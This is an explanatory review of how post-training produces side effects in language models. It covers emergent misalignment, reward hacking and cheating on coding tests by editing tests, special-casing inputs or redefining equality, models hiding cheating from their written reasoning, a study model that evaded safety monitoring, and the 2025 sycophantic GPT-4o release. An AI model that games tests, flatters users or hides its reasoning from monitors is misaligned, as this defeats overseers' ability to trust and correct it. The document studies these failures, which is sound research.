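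*My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, November 2026) still listed scaling laws for reinforcement learning among the field's "vastly underexplored" questions, along with character training, which shapes a model's personality.

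## Why does training one behavior change others?

Training a model on one kind of task can change how it behaves on tasks that seem unrelated. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

Training one behavior changes others partly because a model uses many of the same parameters for everything it does, so an update meant for one kind of request also changes its answers to others. Training examples are also consistent with more than one lesson. A thousand answers containing flawed code could teach a model to write flawed code, to write it only in Python, or to harm users whenever it can. All of these lower the loss on those examples, and the developer doesn't choose which one the model learns.

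### A model with three parameters

In a toy example, a model's tendency to do harm depends on three numbers, which all start at zero. The number s applies to every request, c to requests that look like code, and h to ordinary chat. The model's tendency to do harm is s + c on a coding task and s + h in chat.

Training on harmful code raises s + c to 2. Because s and c affect the sum equally, standard training raises them equally, and both end at 1. The tendency to do harm in chat is now also 1, although the training data contained no chat.

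The developer then adds harmless chat examples, which require s + h to be zero. If training minimizes the squared error, it ends with s at 0.67, c at 1.33 and h at −0.67. Ordinary chat is harmless again, but a chat question that looks like code uses all three numbers:

| Training data | Coding task | Ordinary chat | Chat that looks like code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful code and harmless chat | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

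Real models have billions of parameters and no such neat division among them, but experiments have found both of these patterns.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant always answered coding requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then gave hostile answers and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, affected models answered only 47.4% of the questions correctly, fewer than before the fine-tuning. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

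According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, one with secure code and one in which the assistant wrote insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither control appeared to make the models hostile, so insecure code alone can't explain the hostility. The educational request had changed what the code implied about the assistant.

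Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on this control's educational data and added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The model then gave a significant number of misaligned answers. It had learned something harmful from the educational data, but the original test questions had not brought it out.

Ordinary data can hide the problem in the same way. The researchers mixed insecure code with helpful chat and asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to give the answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers, averaged over several training runs:

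| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared in the Python format even when insecure code made up 5% of the data. Fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 examples of good chat after the insecure code did not remove it. For some questions, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and less common above it. The researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures to check that this pattern wasn't due to chance.

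In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and all the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. But any bad examples that developers miss are also mixed with a great deal of good data, so a model's good behavior on standard questions is weak evidence that those examples did no harm.

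### Cheating on coding tasks

Betley and colleagues chose their harmful examples, but reinforcement learning can produce similar ones by accident. If a model passes a software test without solving the task, the reward makes it more likely to use that trick again. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave in other ways.

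The researchers largely prevented this by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed on the task, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model still cheated and earned the reward, but cheating no longer meant breaking a rule. Ordinary RLHF after the cheating was less effective, leaving a model that behaved well in some contexts and badly in others. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

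Dubiński and colleagues found limits to this remedy as well. Inoculated models behaved well on the standard questions, but the misalignment returned when a question came after the inoculation prompt, a harmless instruction with similar wording, or even an instruction that meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so Anthropic's models may be less affected, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning.

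*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later study from Anthropic, studied cheating on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It did these things to succeed at its current task. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond that task.

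This model would be easy to mistake for a safe one. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the study, reports that its rate of cheating rose from 37% to 97% when the task was impossible. Yet its average score on an automated alignment audit improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20 on a scale where lower is better. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic finds the model more concerning because it behaves normally in everyday use, which makes the problem hard to detect.

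A milder version happened while Anthropic was training a real product, Claude Mythos Preview. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes signs of reward hacking that the company noticed that February. According to details quoted in the commentary, some training environments had mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. It lost little work because the habits had developed gradually and staff had caught them early.

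### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers read what reasoning models write before they answer, partly to catch cheating. Google found out what happens when training penalizes that text. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

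| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the amount of cheating, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end. Cases the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the additional hidden cheating would be new, rather than old cheating that the model had stopped mentioning. The use of words related to cheating fell much more than the estimated number of openly discussed cases, so the model probably also used fewer or vaguer words for the cheating it still discussed.

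The model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and not writing about it let the model keep whatever reward the cheating earned. In a comparable run, done after Google had stopped the reasoning from affecting the reward, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though both runs were small. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

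Training only a model's final answers may still change its written reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. The experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT means chain of thought, or written reasoning) penalized models only for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. The experiments used toy environments, and the researchers only suspect that the same would happen in realistic ones.

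Like Google, Anthropic has had such accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, which was at least the company's second such incident.

### Goblins

Some side effects of training, such as verbal habits, don't involve misconduct. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit that grew over several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. It found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%. The company was not especially alarmed, but both words became much more frequent with GPT-5.4.

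Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from Nerdy, a personality users could select, with instructions to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The personality's instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher.

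OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common with those instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the instructions, they might rise from 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 8,000 without them. In the toy model, this means nearly all the change was in the shared number s rather than in a number specific to Nerdy.

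The habit could then pass from one model to the next through fine-tuning on model-written answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and also mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention them.

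OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence for the cause is weaker than Google's. Still, the reward's preference for creatures, the habit's matching growth with and without the instructions, and the contaminated data all suggest that the reward caused the habit. OpenAI took several months to find the cause, although anyone could detect the habit by searching for a word.

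### A change of character or a change of opening words?

Shared parameters explain why the effects of training can spread, but not why training a model to write insecure code should lead it to praise Nazis in particular. One explanation is that training selects among characters, or personas, that the model learned in pre-training. To predict text from the web, a base model has to imitate honest experts, careless programmers, villains and many others. Post-training makes the model usually play one of these characters, a helpful assistant. Further training on examples of harmful behavior makes it more likely to play a malicious character, which behaves maliciously in other situations too.

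A calculation with two characters shows how quickly this could happen. At first, the model assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being helpful and 1% to it being malicious. A helpful assistant includes insecure code in 1% of its answers, and a malicious one in 90%. One insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 90, which raises its probability to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. But if the user asks for insecure code for a lesson, both characters would write it about equally often, so the probabilities hardly change. Training a neural network isn't the same as updating probabilities like this, but the calculation matches the original result for the educational control.

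Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model usually refuses a dangerous request if its reply begins with an apology, and usually complies if it begins with "Sure". Fine-tuning that changes those opening words could therefore undo the safety training without giving the model a new character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* similarly describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety alignment.

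Lost refusals would explain why a model helps with dangerous requests it used to turn down, but not why it would suggest harmful ideas to someone who says they are bored, since a good answer to that doesn't begin with a refusal. Opening words alone don't easily explain the controls either. Secure code, unrequested insecure code and insecure code requested for a lesson all call for answers that begin in much the same way, but only the unrequested insecure code made models hostile on the standard questions.

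The hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found is harder to interpret. Their Python format dictates how an answer begins, so it could work by changing the opening words. But a fishing-trip prompt, which changes only the subject, also brought out misaligned answers. The model also responded in similar ways to an inoculation prompt and its opposite, which it should not do if it understood what its instructions meant. The researchers suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which depend on cues that may look insignificant. The Anthropic model that cheated for reward but otherwise behaved well fits this description better than that of a wholly malicious character.

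Preliminary work at Anthropic distinguishes between the two explanations more directly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more often or less often, depending on the documents. Because the documents did not show the models how to begin an answer, the change must have come from the documents' descriptions of Claude.

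Overall, the evidence favors the persona explanation for emergent misalignment, as long as a persona can be tied to particular cues. Qi and colleagues' account may still be right about refusals, which they set out to explain.

### Blaming the wrong method

People can attribute even a well-documented side effect to the wrong cause. In 2022, the LessWrong post *Mysteries of mode collapse* described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that many people mistakenly believed was a product of RLHF, gave nearly the same answer every time to questions with many acceptable answers. When asked whether bugs are real, it kept replying that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. Its base model, davinci, gave varied replies.

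The difference was clearer with random numbers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The later model strongly favored 97. With other prompts, the most likely number was often 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. When the prompt made the model imitate a Python interpreter, its probabilities became much more even, so it had not lost the ability to vary its answers.

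Users can raise a setting called temperature to make a model's choices more random, but this didn't restore the variety. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one token has a probability of 99% and the only alternative has 1%, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the first only to 96%, and 1.9 to 92%. In practice there are thousands of alternatives, most of them nonsense. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they quickly became incoherent.

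The post's original title attributed the behavior to RLHF, but *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The author had discussed the behavior with dozens of people for months, and nobody had corrected the assumption. It was a reasonable guess, because RLHF does reduce variety. A policy that Stiennon and colleagues had deliberately over-optimized wrote nearly every summary to the same template, with the same spelling mistakes.

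OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Selecting answers this way can reduce variety even without reinforcement learning. If stock answers and more original ones are equally common at first, but labelers give top marks to 60% of the stock answers and 20% of the original ones, stock answers will make up 75% of the selected examples. If a model learns those proportions and developers repeat the process with its answers, the share rises to 90%.

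RLHF may still have played a part. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned similar behavior from their answers. Commenters on the update suggested comparing davinci, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. One commenter pointed out that outsiders don't know what data any of these models were trained on, so a proper test would require training new models with different methods on known data.

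Developers with full access to their own models can also guess wrong about which training stage produces a behavior. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that, contrary to its expectations, most of Gemini's safety-related behavior seems to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautions that the finding may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

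## How did a flattering version of ChatGPT pass its tests in 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version had done well in most of the checks before release, but it flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The company published a short account of the episode on April 29 and a much fuller one on May 2. Together they describe in unusual detail what OpenAI changed in post-training and how it tested the result.

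### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the model on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. They report that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT also wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for them.

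By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too, so at least two updates with this fault had reached the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

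### Several changes at once

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one update. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not explain what part the fresher data played.

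ChatGPT users can give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used this data as an additional reward in reinforcement learning. The data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and preference data from paid labelers shows the same tendency. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records a user's reaction to an answer before they can find out whether the advice was any good.

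OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy down. This can happen even if nobody touches the primary reward. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with flattery. The primary reward gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Another change to training has the effect of adding 0.2 to the flattering reply. If the starting model finds both replies equally likely and beta, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

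| Rewards in use | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Primary and thumbs | 1.2 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Primary and the other change | 0.8 | 0.7 | 27% |
| All three | 1.2 | 1.3 | 73% |

Either change alone raises the rate of flattering replies from 5% to 27%, so the model still usually gives the frank reply. With both changes, it usually gives the flattering one, even though the primary reward favors frankness by as much as before. The thumbs reward alone could also have this effect if developers multiplied it by more than 1.5. OpenAI hasn't published its rewards or their weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Still, the increase from either change alone suggests that a test that counted flattering replies could have caught the problem early.

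### Automated tests

OpenAI first ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. A sycophantic model can do as well as a frank one on a mathematics problem, because the problem contains no opinion to agree with. The results on the tests of behavior also looked good, but OpenAI later said those tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch the sycophancy.

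Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly checked whether malicious users could do harm with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health, but a request for an opinion on a business plan falls into neither category.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not made that work part of the release process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI partly explains its lack of a test by saying that many more people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice over the previous year, a use that had not been a primary focus.

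### Expert testers

Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk with each new model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Some said this model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if those discussions never reached the formal review. But if the people deciding on the release knew of them, OpenAI had identified the problem before launch and chose not to act on it.

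### Trials on users

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares their behavior with that of users who have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results were positive. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had tested a handful of versions this way and that the one it released, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

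The trial result was weak evidence of quality because the trial measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should earn more of them in a trial, whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering. The trial lacked a measure that training had not used, which is needed to detect over-optimization.

Using A/B tests to choose between models can also favor the most flattering one. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on LessWrong, warns that companies could select models that keep people coming back instead of helping them. But the post estimates that each test provides only one bit of information per proposed update, and says such tests had probably not shaped models much when it was written. In April, the added reward probably did more to make the model flattering than the choice among candidates did.

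### The decision to launch

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' subjective objections were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, citing the positive response from trial users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI had some reason to release the model despite the testers' complaint, since testers sometimes dislike changes that users welcome, and a company that let any vague complaint stop a release would release very little. Its mistake was to treat the good numbers as an answer to the complaint. Suppose one candidate model in ten is badly sycophantic, and testers sense something wrong with 60% of those and 20% of the others. After a complaint, the chance that the candidate is sycophantic is 25%. Good mathematics scores don't change this, since both kinds of model get them. If 90% of sycophantic candidates do well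 with trial users but only 60% of the others do, a successful trial raises the chance to 33%, so in this example the result that reassured OpenAI should have made it slightly more worried.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgment. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated tests and A/B trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had released the April update without much explanation because it expected the effect to be small.

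In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let users choose among several personalities.

### Has sycophancy fallen since?

The clearest improvement was in OpenAI's own next model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the standard version were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The fixed test may overstate the gain because OpenAI trained the model on the same kind of score it used to test it. The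 user trials are better evidence, though OpenAI called them preliminary.

Users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, so OpenAI made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". The company said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its forum. OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

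Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to check about 38,000 real conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

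Anthropic then built training scenarios from the ways people push back in conversations about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7, trained partly on these, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests of relationship advice, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much the new data contributed, because many things changed between the two models. It later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

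Independent tests give a less favorable picture. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who was sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. The user kept arguing for up to 25 turns and adapted each argument to the last reply. A model failed only if it asserted the false claim as its own view. Another set of questions rested on stereotypes. These are the cumulative failure rates:

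| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Ignorance explains few of these failures. On the false facts, these models gave the correct position in their first answer 92–98% of the time. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the failures they analyzed. Few real users argue so persistently, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers, including its own. The study also included no older models from the same companies, so it can't show a trend. It does show that a short test can miss most of the failures.

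An easy test can also miss sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no sycophancy on simple questions in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and question type, and the researchers took this as a sign that the questions had become too easy. Claude Haiku 4.5's sycophancy rates on these questions were between 0% and 3.3%. But with ordinary step-by-step prompting, it accepted the writer's framing in five of ten sampled personal disputes in which the writer was at fault.

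*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the broadest comparison over time, found no improvement. The researchers sent 102 models from 17 companies 60 opening messages about economic choices, each stating which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. There was no significant trend from 2024 to September 2026 in this tendency or in how much the models flattered or agreed with users. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o may therefore be real even if the industry as a whole has not changed much.

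### What flattery does to users

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which about 1,500 people made economic choices with or without a short chat with an AI model. Although 62% of the model's arguments supported the user's leaning, the chats narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The arguments still included points people hadn't considered, and people may have discounted the model's bias. When the researchers instructed the model to be more supportive, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the chats barely narrowed the gap.

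Personal conflicts may be different. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University. Across 11 models, AI approved of users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who talked with a sycophantic model became surer they were right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison group talked with a model told not to be sycophantic, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better without AI.

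The studies also differ on whether people want flattery, which matters for any company that tests models on its users. Cheng and Jurafsky's participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more supportive version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary model in that study was already sycophantic, so people may like some flattery but not more than they already get. If so, user trials would tend to preserve sycophancy rather than increase it.

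### A missing test, or a limit of testing?

There is a strong case that the April failure was one of process and could be repaired. Sycophancy was already against OpenAI's own rules, a competitor had a test for it, and some of OpenAI's staff noticed it before launch. When the company measured sycophancy and trained against it, the rate fell within months. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's second account to a good post-mortem of an outage. Engineers use such reports to add checks for whatever failed, and a service can become very reliable this way even though nobody foresaw every fault.

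The opposing argument is that checks added this way always cover the previous failure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new sets of test questions, including one on emotional reliance, with an October 2025 model update, months after the company learned of distressing conversations. OpenAI itself wrote, "Our evals won't catch everything", and nobody could reasonably have been expected to test for a model's fondness for goblins. Tang and colleagues found that a test can miss even the behavior it is meant to detect if it is too short. Training against one fault can also encourage its opposite, as Anthropic's "wet blanket" answers suggest.

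The evidence favors the first explanation for the sycophancy in April 2025, because a modest test for this known fault would probably have stopped the release. But we can infer little from that about faults nobody has named. Companies have to guard against those with methods that don't require knowing what to look for, such as letting testers delay a launch over a vague objection, releasing to a few people first, and being able to withdraw a model quickly.

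These methods work best when a fault is obvious. Users complained about the April update right away, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Harm that builds up over weeks in private conversations is harder to see. Altman had been receiving emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, though such cases can't establish how much the model contributed.

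## Do checkable rewards, written rules and AI judges make post-training more exact?

The thumbs-up clicks that helped make GPT-4o flattering recorded what users liked in the moment, and paid labelers' choices have similar faults. The main substitutes are programs that check answers, written rules, and AI models that act as judges. All three can give more consistent rewards than people do, but if those rewards favor a mistake, training will repeatedly push the model toward it.

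### Programs that check answers

Someone has to build the check before a program can run it. SemiAnalysis describes how this works for SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, and expects AI companies to use a similar process. The process starts with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from the code-sharing site GitHub and keeps those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program runs the tests on the code before and after the original developer's fix. A task qualifies only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. Of the original pull requests, 21,336 become tasks, which is fewer than 5%.

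DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

Rewarding a model for passing such tests removes the rater's taste from the reward. A well-built test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, and a confident explanation doesn't raise the reward. Errors can still get through because tests cover only some of what the code should do. If the tests for a prime-number function try only 7 and 9, a function that returns "prime" for 7 and "not prime" for everything else will pass. Programmers call this special-casing, and it is a common form of reward hacking.

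Hard tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model tries a trick that always passes in 1% of its attempts, and solves the task honestly in 5% of the rest. Tricks then make up 17% of the rewarded attempts. If training makes the model use tricks in 17% of its next attempts, and it still solves the task honestly in 5% of the rest, tricks will make up 80% of the rewarded attempts in that round. On a task that the model solves honestly half the time, the shares after the same two rounds are only 2% and 4%. If a mistake in the tests makes every honest solution fail, every rewarded attempt is a trick.

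### How often do models cheat?

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such impossible tasks on purpose by changing the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed must have cheated. When the researchers changed one expected value per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9% of those that asked for a single short program.

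The models edited the tests, wrote code that treated the test inputs as special cases, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. Some wrote functions that counted their calls and gave a different answer the second time. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the setup. In these comparisons, each task had two tests that contradicted each other:

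| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short programs | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short programs | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Real software | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Real software | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Real software | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
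| Option to stop and ask for a person | Real software | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. But instructions don't always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a case in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 95% when the prompt also asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

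Evaluators also find cheating on tasks that models could complete honestly. In June 2025, METR reported that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, where it could see the scoring code. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in under 1% of runs. METR (2026) later detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR could not give a firm estimate of how long a task Sol can complete, because the result depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating.

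Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models cheated in every capability evaluation it examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate on the institute's hacking tasks at 14.1%.

The newest cheating rates vary widely between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on a December test of 25 scenarios by the safety firm Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

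These tests use different tasks and definitions of cheating, so they can't show whether cheating has become more or less common overall, only that a low rate is possible on a given test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. It advises weighing such results against the failures that remain, the limits of monitoring and evidence on whether the model can tell when it is being tested.

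### Better tests

In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer learn from the tests. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance and stopped much of Claude Opus 4.1's cheating, though models could still write code tailored to the specific tests they had read.

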